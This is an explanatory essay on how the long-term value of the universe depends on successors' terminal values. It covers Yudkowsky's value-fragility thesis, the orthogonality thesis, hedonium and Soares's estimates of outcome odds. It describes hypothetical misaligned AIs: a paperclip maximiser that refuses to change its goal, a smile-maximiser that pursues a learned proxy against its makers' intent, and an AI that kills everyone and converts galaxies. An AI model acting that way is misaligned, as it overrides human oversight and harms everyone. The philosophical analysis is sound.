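# How the far future depends on which values survive

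## What future agents could do with the universe, and how to compare the results

Moral philosophers who study the long-term future of intelligent life draw on cosmology and artificial intelligence research. They ask what would become of the matter and energy within reach if a civilisation from Earth spread to other stars, and how good or bad the result would be. That civilisation might consist of humans, their much-altered descendants, or machines. A "successor" here is any being, biological or artificial, that takes control of the future from present humans.

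Writers on the subject disagree about how much the value of the future depends on what the successors want. Some think the future would be nearly worthless unless its rulers inherited human values in detail. Others would welcome almost any society of flourishing minds. Still others would rather fill space with simple pleasure, or care most that there is little suffering. They disagree partly about facts, such as what artificial minds would want or feel, but some of the disagreement would remain even if they agreed on all the facts.

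### Wanting a thing for its own sake

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants because it leads to something else. Someone who saves up to hear an orchestra values the money instrumentally and the music, probably, terminally. Something can also be valued in both ways, as when most people want to go on living both for its own sake and so that they can finish their projects. Software that can copy itself, however, might care about its survival only as a means, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he calls terminal values "final goals".

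The distinction is less clear in people than in theory. Bostrom noted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that humans have competing drives and ideals, and often no obvious top goal. Olle Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, made messy human motivation one of his four tests of the theory that Bostrom and others built on the distinction. The phrase "what future agents want" can therefore be exact for a machine with an explicit goal, but for a society of people it is shorthand for a shifting mixture of drives and ideals.

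At present, technology explains much of the difference between good and bad outcomes. A medieval king and a modern health minister may both want to cure sick children, but only the minister has antibiotics. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom gives a reason to expect this to change. According to his Technological Completion Conjecture, if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Research priorities would then affect when each capability arrives, but not which capabilities civilisation eventually obtains.

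If the conjecture is true, two civilisations that last long enough end up with the same capabilities. They would probably also seek the same resources, because matter, energy and time can serve almost any goal once technology is mature. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that once someone can build a self-copying spacecraft, a single successful launch could in time settle a large part of the observable universe, so expansion is worthwhile even for an agent with small ambitions. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences for the planet, or computers to work out how best to run it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to recheck that it had 32. If capabilities and resources are the same, the agents can differ only in what they do with them, which depends on their terminal values.

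This argument has gaps, and Bostrom names several. Some capabilities may stay out of reach however long anyone tries. A society may also leave a capability unused, since laws, institutions and luck affect what it does with its technology. An agent that starts late may find that rivals already hold all the accessible resources. Some terminal values, such as a wish to leave other worlds untouched, count directly against expansion, although the outcome still follows from what the agent wants. The argument makes it plausible that values matter more than technology in the long run, provided that the agents who hold those values also control the resources.

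### How much there is to use

The affectable universe is the part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach or influence. Toby Ord (2021) proposed the name in *The Edges of Our Universe*, which gives the region a radius of 16.5 billion light years. The region has an edge because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now beyond that distance, and nothing travels faster than light. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so less than 5% of the galaxies in it are still within reach.

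Ord estimates the number of galaxies inside by assuming 0.0009 galaxies for each cube of space a million light years on a side. That gives about 17.5 billion, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. For stars he gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²³, so the usual round figure of 10²² could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. *A Map of the Universe* separately estimates the number of stars that our radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹, towards the low end of Ord's range.

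These figures are upper limits. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so spacecraft travelling at only a tenth of the speed of light would reach a thousandth as much matter. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either. The figures also assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. A horizon of this kind exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). If the acceleration faded permanently, the limit on reachable galaxies could therefore disappear.

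Delay would lose only a small proportion of the galaxies a civilisation could reach. About three of the twenty billion slip out of reach every year, which is one part in five billion, and a wait of a million years would lose about 0.02%. Ord concludes that a year's delay would make up for this loss if it improved what the civilisation went on to do in each galaxy by one part in five billion.

How many lives the stars could support also depends on how future agents use them. An older estimate by Bostrom, which appears on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, was that humanity could reach 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars. He estimated that these could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives in total, or about 10⁵⁸ digital human minds. The second population is 10²³ times the first, while the uncertainty about the number of stars is only a factor of 100.

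### Three things the universe could become

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Carl Shulman introduced the word in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) for computing hardware that runs whatever conscious programs yield the most pleasure for the energy they use. In animals, pleasure and pain evolved to steer behaviour towards food and away from injury, but hedonium's pleasure would not need to guide behaviour. Hedonium would need no bodies, landscapes or conversation unless pleasure depends on them. Shulman allows that pleasure may involve reflection, memory and decision-making, so the smallest working unit could be very simple or something like a mind. He also introduced the word "dolorium" for the opposite, hardware optimised for pain. "Utilitronium" is often a synonym for hedonium, though the EA Forum's *Hedonium*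 entry also gives a broader meaning, matter optimised for whatever one thinks is ultimately valuable. In the pure form of this outcome, nearly all reachable matter becomes hedonium or the equipment that powers it.

The stock example of an arbitrary goal is the paperclip maximiser, a powerful agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. In Bostrom's early published version, a team of well-meaning programmers makes a mistake, and the resulting system turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Such an agent would turn most matter into paperclips and use the rest for machinery to make, count and guard them. It would improve its own intelligence, but only because intelligence helps it make paperclips. Some writers think a future like this is the likely default if nobody succeeds in giving powerful AI better goals. Counting the grains of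 sand on a beach or calculating the digits of pi would serve equally well as the example goal. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* page has renamed the example after tiny molecular squiggles, because many readers thought it was about a machine that somebody had ordered to make paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whom the page credits with the first version, says he meant a machine whose makers aimed at something else and whose internal workings settled on a goal that looks arbitrary to humans.

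A cosmopolitan society would contain many kinds of mind, most of them probably very unlike ours. Its members might be biological, artificial or both, and they might have their own projects, friendships and pleasures, or things with no human counterpart. Arbital's *Cosmopolitan value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, describes a "weird and wonderful intergalactic civilization" whose non-organic inhabitants appreciate their daily lives in ways present humans would not understand. A visitor from our time might find it bizarre and need to learn a great deal about it before seeing much worth having there. People with cosmopolitan values welcome the flourishing of such minds, but they need not want every part of space to look alike, and some regions might be quite human.

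These are pure types. Twenty billion galaxies leave room for mixtures, and agents with different wants could divide the space between them.

### Putting numbers on futures

To claim that one future would be "far better" than another is easy and not very informative. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, in an essay written with Fin Moorhouse, makes such claims exact by fixing two points. Extinction gets the value 0. A best feasible future gets the value 1. It is the future humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of what a very well-informed forecaster would expect. The number for any other future comes from comparing it with a gamble between those two. A future F is worth p if a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a chance p of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise:

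v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

In what the two authors call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals suffer very little. After some thought, an evaluator might judge a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction to be better than a guarantee of this utopia. She would then value the utopia below 0.5, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. If she still judges the gamble better when the chance of the best future is 30%, judges the guarantee better at 10%, and judges the two equally good at 20%, then common-sense utopia is worth 0.2 to her.

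She can now compare plans. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to reach this future, her overall prospect is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Raising the chance of survival to 90% would add 0.02. Raising the quality of the future from 0.2 to 0.3, with survival still at 80%, would add 0.08.

Another evaluator could give the same society a very different number. Suppose someone thinks value is strictly proportional to the number of equally happy lives. If common-sense utopia stays around one star and the best feasible future uses 10²² stars just as well, they would value the utopia at about 10⁻²². They must then consider a guarantee of that utopia no better than a 1 in 10²² chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. Anyone who rejects that comparison doesn't hold this view. The scale shows what a moral view implies, but it can't show that the view is right.

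Some futures are worse than extinction, so no gamble between extinction (value 0) and the best feasible future (value 1) is equally bad. To value such a future, we can instead find the chance q at which a gamble between the best feasible future (chance q) and the bad future (chance 1 − q) is exactly as good as extinction. The bad future is then worth −q/(1 − q), which is −1 if q is 50% and −9 if q is 90%.

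On this scale, "as good as" compares the value of two prospects, not whether it is permissible to choose them. A person could judge a gamble better than a guarantee and still think it very wrong to take that risk on behalf of everybody else. The zero point, extinction, involves a moral judgement, because MacAskill and Moorhouse define it as the human population going to zero with no morally valuable successor in its place. Whether a universe run by a paperclip maximiser counts as extinction therefore depends on whether the maximiser has moral value, which is disputed.

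Not every moral view yields such numbers. The method uses a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which requires the view to rank every pair of prospects, to do so consistently, and to meet two technical conditions on how gambles combine. Some people think that certain outcomes are incomparable. They may hold, for example, that a small, ancient, deeply spiritual civilisation is neither better nor worse than a vast and inventive one, and that the two aren't equal either, since slightly improving one wouldn't make it better than the other. There is then a range of values of p at which neither option is better, instead of a single balancing chance. Such a view may still give a partial ranking, and perhaps a range in place of a number.

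Other people reject the idea of impartial goodness. They think an outcome can be good for a person or a nation, but not simply good, so we can't say whether a guarantee is "better" than a gamble without saying for whom. MacAskill replies that even they need some substitute for impartial goodness, since they too will want to call a future with a trillion tortured people worse than one with a billion slightly unhappy people. That seems right, but it only shows that they can rank some stark cases, not that they can assign a number to every future.

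### What is good for one mind, and for many

A numerical value for a whole future usually depends on some account of what makes a single life go well, and philosophers work with three main ones. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for anyone in itself, and only pain is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry distinguishes this claim about value from the psychological claim that only pleasure and pain motivate people. Objective list theorists hold that other things are also good in themselves, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Theron Pummer (2017) observes that most of them include pleasure on the list. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what she wants, though they need to specify what they mean by "wants".

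For most practical purposes today, it hardly matters which theory of wellbeing is right, because money, health and schooling tend to make people happier, give them more of the goods on objective lists and get them more of what they want. A civilisation that could design minds from scratch could produce one of these without the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine "happiness machines" that experience bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. A hedonist could count each machine's life as excellent, even though it would lack almost everything on many objective lists. Anyone who thinks that doing well is just getting what you want must also decide whether a paperclip maximiser does well when it gets its paperclips.

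The comparison also depends on how we add up the value of different lives. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, each life contributes its wellbeing minus some positive critical level, so a life below that level reduces the total. If the same resources could support either a million people with wellbeing of 100 each or a billion people with wellbeing of 1 each, the total view values the small population at 100 million and the large one at a billion, making the large one ten times better. With a critical level of 5, the small population is worth 95 million and the large one is worth minus four billion, even though each of those billion lives is mildly good for the person living it.

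Length of life also matters. Digital minds might exist for just a few minutes to do one task. If each brief life contains only a little wellbeing, a future full of them could be excellent on the total view and worse than nothing on a critical-level view. A galaxy of hedonium could be counted as a single enormous life or as trillions of lives lasting a second each. If the total pleasure is the same, the total view values both equally, but on a critical-level view the galaxy could be good if counted as one life and bad if counted as trillions.

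### With or without objective moral facts

Moral realists and anti-realists can both give a future the value 0.2, though doing so can sound like a claim about facts of value that hold whatever anyone thinks, which realists accept and anti-realists deny. Anti-realists can still care how the future goes and worry that it will go against their values. MacAskill suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can speak of her values on reflection, meaning what she would endorse after learning more and thinking longer under good conditions. She can then make all the same comparisons with gambles, judging them by those values.

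The two positions still differ after this translation. If there are moral facts, very intelligent agents might all discover them and come to want the same things. An anti-realist has less reason to expect this. But even a realist can't assume it, because, as Bostrom points out, an agent might be superb at predicting and planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts or be moved by them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but even if he was right, the man could be extremely good at getting what he wants.

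## The view that a good future needs detailed inheritance from human values

If the terminal values of future agents decide what becomes of the reachable stars, it matters how closely those values must resemble ours for the result to be any good. In *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". He thought this claim relied on more of his writing for the blog than any other single statement. The essay mostly states the conclusion, because a full defence would have meant going back over three quarters of his posts.

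Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to criticise and revise their own morals. A woman who decides that her dislike of foreigners is unjust has used one part of her values to correct another. A successor that inherited her metamorals could also drop the dislike, and much else that people now believe. The thesis therefore allows enormous moral change, as long as what guides it comes from us. It also allows future beings to be very strange. Yudkowsky says he would be happy with a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures he couldn't empathise with and whose life stories he could never understand. He expects something like that if things go right, and a dull future if the chain of inheritance breaks.

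Two years later Yudkowsky made the case in a paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, and published a much shorter version as *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). The paper answers two common reactions to the problem of how to make a superintelligent machine turn out well. Some people propose a simple design they think will be enough. Others reply that it is unnecessary, or wrong, to constrain what we create. Yudkowsky thinks the problem can be solved, but not simply, and he recommends that a machine first learn human values in detail, then reflect on them and put them in order.

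### Three minds that each lack one value

Yudkowsky's best-known support for the thesis is a set of thought experiments in *Value is Fragile*. In each, a mind has nearly all human values and the power to reshape everything it can reach.

In one example, a mind has every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It works out the best possible experience by its own standards, then replays it everywhere until the end of time. The experience might be a moment of friendship or insight that any of us would be glad to have once. The example is meant to show that an almost complete description of human values can still lead to a worthless future.

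Another mind knows exactly which feelings people enjoy, but doesn't care whether the feelings are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, though it has done none of these things. It even feels that its life is full of novelty. Yudkowsky compares it to an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its user any experiences she likes while she floats in a tank. He aims the example at people who think a good future requires only good feelings.

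The remaining mind has the opposite fault. It wants real discoveries and achievements but places no value on conscious experience, so it becomes, or builds, an unconscious system that goes on discovering things. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't quite know whether such a system is possible, and it is still an open question whether powerful minds can lack consciousness. If they can, a universe could contain many impressive accomplishments and still matter to no one.

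He claims that more than one possible omission would be fatal on its own, though not that every omission would be. His verdicts still assume a particular view of what is valuable. A hedonist would call endless repetition of a blissful experience an excellent outcome, and wouldn't much mind that the bliss was about nothing. The examples persuade people who already think that variety, contact with reality and consciousness are all needed, and that a large amount of one can't make up for the absence of another.

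The examples also depend on how powerful the minds in them are. A person who never got bored would still have to eat, get on with colleagues and put up with the weather, so her life would contain a good deal of variety even if she didn't want it. A mind with mature technology can remove all such outside sources of variety. Leaving a value out altogether is also different from giving it slightly the wrong weight. Researchers have begun to model the second case mathematically, as in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026).

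### The argument behind the examples

The reasoning that Yudkowsky spread over many posts comes down to something like this:

1. Human values are many, and they come from a particular evolutionary history that could have gone differently.
2. Intelligence does not supply them. A mind can be extremely capable and want almost anything.
3. Valuable things come into existence only where an agent that values them works to produce them.
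4. So if a powerful agent with an arbitrary goal controls the future, the future will contain almost nothing of value.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* bases its claim that human values are many on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to want for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, love, freedom and adventure. The list is long, and most of its items are hard to define in a way that separates the valuable cases from the worthless ones. *Complexity of value* concludes that nobody could write the list out as a page of computer code. It also concedes that this can't be established definitely without settling what morality is, since some theory might yet show that a simple principle lies underneath.

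Yudkowsky explains in *Thou Art Godshatter* why evolution would have left us with so many separate wants. Natural selection favours genes that spread, but our ancestors would not have known how to pursue that goal directly. Nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and biologists worked out the full range of causes of reproductive success only in the last century. Evolution instead produced creatures with wants that had tended to help spread genes, such as a taste for sugar, an interest in sex and affection for children. People want these things for their own sake, so they enjoy sex even when contraception stops it from spreading their genes.

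*In Praise of Boredom* treats boredom in the same way. Yudkowsky claims that the human wish for a steady supply of moderate novelty is a terminal value. Any agent that has to learn about the world must choose between trying new options and using the best one it has found, but it can do this without getting bored. An agent that will eat a thousand dinners in a town with fifty restaurants might spend the first hundred sampling them and the other nine hundred eating the best meal it had found. It would have explored exactly as much as was useful, but most people would still want some variety on the nine-hundredth evening. Evolved aliens might or might not share this desire for variety.

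One participant in an online discussion of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* objected that an agent that explores only for the sake of its goals would still stop repetitive behaviour while there was more to learn. He added that learning how to expand through a galaxy would take a very long time because the experiments are so large. Someone else compared this to saying that efficient machines feel hunger whenever they need fuel. The first objection weakens the idea that the universe would settle into one pattern almost at once. But it doesn't show that the results would be worth having, because a million years of varied engineering trials might contain nothing that anybody would want to live through.

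### Why intelligence is not supposed to help

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. "Intelligence" here means effectiveness at solving problems with limited knowledge and resources, and doesn't include wisdom or good taste.

The idea resembles David Hume's view that reason alone doesn't tell us what to want. A chess program that searches for the strongest move could use nearly the same search to find the weakest one if its programmer reversed the scores. Improving the search would then make the program better at losing. On this view, more intelligence makes an agent's predictions more accurate, and the agent's goal determines what it does with them.

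Even a brilliant machine could keep a silly goal, because it would have to judge any change to that goal by the values it already had. A paperclip maximiser would predict that becoming a music lover would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would not change. Bostrom's 2003 paper allows that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking, but says it is still up to the designers to specify what the machine originally wants. Bostrom thus separates working out what is right from caring about it, a separation that others dispute. A summary of the philosopher David Chalmers' "The Singularity" presents this as a choice between Hume and Kant. If Kant was correct that reason itself leads to morality, a more rational machine would have better values, but people would also be less able to choose them.

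The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen raises a different objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the kind of AI system behind Claude and ChatGPT, because they learn from an immense amount of human writing and, he thinks, absorb human values along with human knowledge. He also thinks that any intelligence needs values. There are far too many possible actions and consequences for any physical computer to evaluate, so a mind needs some sense of what is relevant before it can think at all. An agent with intelligence and only a single bare goal would face more possibilities than it could handle, so he regards the paperclip maximiser as physically unrealistic.

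The computational point seems too strong. People run businesses and win wars without evaluating every consequence, and an agent that pursued paperclips with good shortcuts could be dangerous without ever finding the true maximum. It would need only a sense of what is relevant to making paperclips. The point about human writing is more serious, because the orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones a given way of building minds will produce. But if training on human text does pass on human values, that is a form of inheritance. Yudkowsky's condition would still apply, though it would be easier to meet than he feared. Heylighen himself thinks work remains to ensure that the models apply the ethical values they have learned.

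### Paperclips and smiling faces

The paperclip maximiser illustrates the whole argument, but accounts of its origin conflict. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* entry, Bostrom first described it in a 2003 paper. Heylighen traces it to Bostrom's work of 2012 and 2014, which is clearly too late. The Alignment Forum's page attributes the original idea to Yudkowsky. Bostrom's 2003 paper is at least an early published statement of the idea, and he and Yudkowsky may well have discussed it before then.

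According to the LessWrong entry, paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips. A machine that wanted to cure cancer would invite readers to sympathise with its goal. In the entry's example, a paperclip maximiser with roughly human intelligence might begin by collecting paperclips, earning money to buy them or manufacturing them. It would then become dangerous by repeatedly raising its own intelligence in pursuit of the same goal.

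Yudkowsky's second example began as a reply to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed that superintelligent machines should maximise human happiness. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine might measure its success by counting smiling faces, in which case the easiest way to succeed would be to fill the universe with microscopic ones. In a 2015 contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, he described how this could happen through learning. Engineers show a system pictures of happy, smiling people and label them as good. At first the system makes living people smile, and the engineers take this as evidence that their method works. Once the system can build things molecule by molecule, it can make smiling faces without people.

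Hibbard and others have objected, as Heylighen reports, that a machine which confused happiness with smiles would hardly count as intelligent. But the example doesn't depend on the machine being confused. It could understand perfectly well that its makers meant happiness and still want the pattern it learned from the pictures, because knowing what they meant gives it no reason to want something else. The example does require a machine whose goal differs from its makers' intentions in this way, and how often training produces one is an empirical question.

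### Why its defenders deny being parochial

An obvious complaint about Yudkowsky's thesis is that it is provincial. Humans are one species on one planet, and it seems arrogant to say that everything not shaped by human values is worthless. He gives this complaint to an imaginary critic near the start of *Value is Fragile*, and says that he once shared the attitude behind it. As a boy he read science fiction in which the villains enslaved aliens for looking different, and the heroes knew this was wrong.

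He answers that the heroes' attitude is a human value too. Only some humans, he says, want a universe with many kinds of mind in it, and a paperclip maximiser does not. People who say "let the future go its own way" picture strange and wonderful civilisations because their own values have already filtered out the dull possibilities. Someone can drop an old rule for making mousetraps in order to build a better mousetrap, but she needs some idea of what "better" means, and if she drops every rule she ends up with a heap of wood shavings.

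Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book with Yudkowsky on the danger of superhuman AI, defends the same position with two parables in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. In one, travellers from Earth meet the Ant Queen's Horde and greet its drones as brethren. The drones reply that they would love to kill the humans, take their resources and lay eggs in their corpses, but will trade because the humans are too strong. The travellers ask whether the ants are sentient. The drones say that the queen is, but they don't see why it matters. The humans had assumed that anything able to feel would respect the feelings of others, and the drones tell them that this is peculiar to humans. The travellers' sincere goodwill towards the queen doesn't make her return it.

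The other parable is about complexity. An AI engineer likes complex things, so he is reassured that an AI's values probably won't be simple. The AI then kills everyone, tears stars apart for fuel, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. Vaguely human figures perform exaggerated dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training, and no two of their utterances are alike. Nobody is watching, because the AI never had feelings and has long since taken itself apart to make room for more shows. This universe would score high on a measure of complexity. Soares includes it because people often suppose that a future not filled with paperclips would be close to a good one.

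Soares also uses ice cream to separate two kinds of desire. He prefers vanilla to chocolate, and doesn't care whether an AI does. He also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and alien minds to get whatever alien satisfaction they seek, and he does want an AI to care about that. When he says that an AI must have human values, his critics think he means preferences like the one for vanilla. They say that an AI will come to respect all minds without our help. Soares thinks this assumes that the AI will, by luck, come to care about one quite specific thing that humans happen to care about.

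In earlier work, which Rob Bensinger expanded into an essay, Soares distinguished this attitude from indifference. Cosmopolitan values, as he understands them, don't average the wishes of every possible agent. If the ant-people were about to wipe out a gentler and less advanced species, a good cosmopolitan would bargain with the ants to protect the victims, and wouldn't become less compassionate as a concession to the ants. Soares would be glad for humanity to meet aliens even though humanity would then control fewer stars. But he wouldn't hand over stars just to equalize the shares, because he expects humans to do more with them by cosmopolitan standards.

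This answers the charge that the thesis is prejudiced against machines or aliens as such. It doesn't fully answer a critic who says Soares's cosmopolitanism is still his own and he has no neutral ground for preferring it to the ant queen's outlook. Soares accepts this. He thinks there is no neutral ground, and that the critic's unease about favouring human values is itself a human value.

### Seven classes of future

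In the same essay, Soares and Bensinger sorted possible futures into seven classes so that Soares could estimate how likely each one was. They judged each future by what becomes of the region that a civilisation from Earth could reach before it met the cosmic horizon or the defended borders of aliens. A future counts as good if it is better than leaving that region empty and bad if it is worse, much as extinction has the value 0 on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future.

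The table gives shortened versions of their definitions and Soares's odds for one case. In that case, humans never build superintelligence or greatly raise their own intelligence, and neither aliens nor alien machines ever overpower them.

| Class | What it means | Odds | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 10 | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious human civilisations | 50 | 68% |
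| Pretty Good | Worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 2 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty region | 1 | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as is physically possible | about 0 | under 0.5% |

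Soares doubts that humans without superintelligence would be left alone for long. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually defeat them, a 30% chance that an AI that had escaped its alien makers' control would do so, and a 20% chance that humans would keep their region. The chance that humans reach either kind of utopia by their own efforts is then 20% of 82%, or about one in six.

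He treats Strong Utopia as all but certain if humans succeed in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. This claim is less bold than it sounds, because it assumes that every problem of aiming has been solved. It leaves aside whether the people in charge would choose ideals worth aiming at.

If a superintelligence has goals that don't match what people would ideally want, he gives about a 90% chance that the universe will largely lack conscious experience and about a 10% chance that the result will be better than nothing.

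In the remaining case, a randomly chosen alien species that has solved its own version of the problem takes over our region tomorrow. Soares is very unsure about this case, but his best guess is that the outcome would be much better than an empty universe, and that cruel aliens are fairly rare. He also suspects that this outcome would have orders of magnitude less cosmopolitan value than a future run by humans of ordinary intelligence. He thinks it more likely than not that few advanced alien species are conscious, but he can imagine people deciding, after reflection, that unconscious aliens with a rich history and culture are still worth having around.

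He calls all these probabilities "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", and they aren't based on a quantitative model. They aren't evidence about how the future will go, but they make his view precise enough to compare with Yudkowsky's, and the two views differ on aliens.

### From "contingent" to "worthless"

An alien species inherits nothing from human morals, so if *Value is Fragile* is literally correct, a universe controlled by aliens should be worth almost nothing. Soares guesses that it would be much better than an empty one. He agrees with Yudkowsky that human values are contingent, but their contingency is not enough to show that everything else is worthless.

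Values are contingent if they could have been different, but how different they could easily have been is a separate question. Eyes are contingent too, and they have evolved many times because many animals benefit from seeing. It may be just as useful for animals to have something like pleasure that draws them towards food and something like pain that drives them from danger. Suppose humans die out and the descendants of octopuses build a civilisation with science and music. Many people would prefer that to a planet where no civilisation ever arose again, and would give up something to bring it about. Others say that nothing that happens after humans are gone matters to them. They then have to say at what point in our own ancestry, from the apes to the first humans, lives became worth more than paperclips.

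Yudkowsky could weaken his claim to one about proportions. Suppose the octopus future is worth 0.001 on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. It would then lack 99.9% of the achievable value, and "almost nothing of worth" would describe it fairly. But if value is proportional to the resources put to good use, an octopus future spanning twenty billion galaxies would be as good as twenty million galaxies used as well as possible. A universe of paperclips would have none of that value. The weaker claim is reasonable, but making it means giving up the claim that a future without human inheritance will be a universe "tiled with paperclips".

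The ant queen raises a further difficulty for this view, because cosmopolitan values are partly about other minds getting what they want. If the queen is conscious and enjoys her life, a person with cosmopolitan values has some reason to be pleased about a galaxy of contented ant queens, even though none of them cares about anyone else. Her life can have value even though her indifference to us makes her dangerous to live near. So agents that don't share our values can still produce things that are good by our values, provided their lives can go well and they try to make them go well.

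Natural selection is also a counterexample to the claim that valuable things appear only where an agent that values them sets out to produce them. It has no values, yet it produced every mind on Earth, including the ones that now value things. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, calling evolution's stupidity "morally miraculous". A more careful version of the claim would apply only to powerful agents that leave nothing to chance. Evolution was slow and wasteful, which left room for music and friendship to develop. An agent that can rearrange every atom for its own purposes will remove whatever doesn't serve them, or at least won't go out of its way to keep it. This version is plausible, but it depends on how complete the agent's control is. If many agents share power, or the strongest one uses only part of its power, there might again be room for valuable things that no agent set out to produce.

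Even a very narrow target can be hit. Very few possible arrangements of matter can fly, but natural selection produced birds and engineers produced aeroplanes. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this analogy to good futures in its essay *Convergence and Compromise*. We can infer little from the number of worthless goals an agent might have until we know what process produced its goals.

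Soares expects evolved aliens to share more of our values than AI systems do, because evolution shaped them for reproduction over many generations, often in societies, while developers train an AI for whatever makes it capable soonest. One participant in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* summarized Yudkowsky's similar reasoning as implying perhaps a 5% chance that aliens would be nice and roughly 0% for machine learning systems, though these figures are the commenter's illustration. Another argument in that discussion is that humans care at least a little about what cows want, even though cows are powerless, but this kindness may depend on so many accidents of our history that another process would probably miss some of them. Unlike aliens, however, current AI systems start by learning almost entirely from human writing. To show that machines will leave the universe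 worthless, one has to show that what they learn from that writing is too shallow or that later training destroys it, and the accidental origin of human values can't establish either.

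## The view that the best future is filled with simple bliss

Some hedonists think the endless replay of one blissful experience, which Yudkowsky offered as an example of a ruined future, would be close to the best one possible. They agree with him that powerful agents with the wrong goal would waste the universe. But they think the right goal is the simple one of maximizing pleasure and minimizing pain, so our successors would need to inherit only that concern from us. By that standard, agents who filled the galaxies with varied and interesting societies might still waste nearly all of those galaxies.

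### From pleasure to hedonium

The argument starts from the claim that only how experiences feel matters in itself. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, held this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that it is for pain and pleasure alone "to point out what we ought to do". In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Sharon Hewitt Rawlette defends a modern version, in which the phrase "good in itself" gets its meaning from the felt pleasantness of pleasure. Similarly, a person in agony can tell from the feeling itself that the agony is bad.

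These hedonists also hold that pleasures and pains add up, and that it doesn't matter whose they are. Adding them up requires a common scale, and it isn't obvious that one exists. The pleasure of a hot bath seems to have little in common with the pleasure of understanding a proof. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen grants that some of our intuitions support a common scale and others count against it. He concludes that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary, much as all sounds vary in loudness.

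Matter and energy are limited, even across twenty billion galaxies, and a joule used by one mind isn't available to another. So if only pleasure counts, and every unit of it counts equally, the best use of matter is whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per joule, whether or not it includes people.

In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, the British philosopher David Pearce (2019) suggests that this conclusion went unnoticed for so long because utilitarians first wrote for legislators, who could change laws but had to take human nature as they found it. Mature biotechnology would remove that restriction. Pearce thinks classical utilitarianism, which counts pleasure and pain equally, would then require what he calls a "utilitronium shockwave". Self-copying probes would spread at close to the speed of light and convert everything they reached, including humans and other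 animals, into uniform bliss. A utilitarian can't dismiss this as too remote to think about, because she gives a pleasure ten thousand years from now the same weight as one today.

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who puts the prevention of suffering first. He isn't recommending the shockwave, though, and has spent thirty years arguing instead for redesigning living things so that they move between degrees of great happiness and never suffer.

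### How much pleasure a joule could buy

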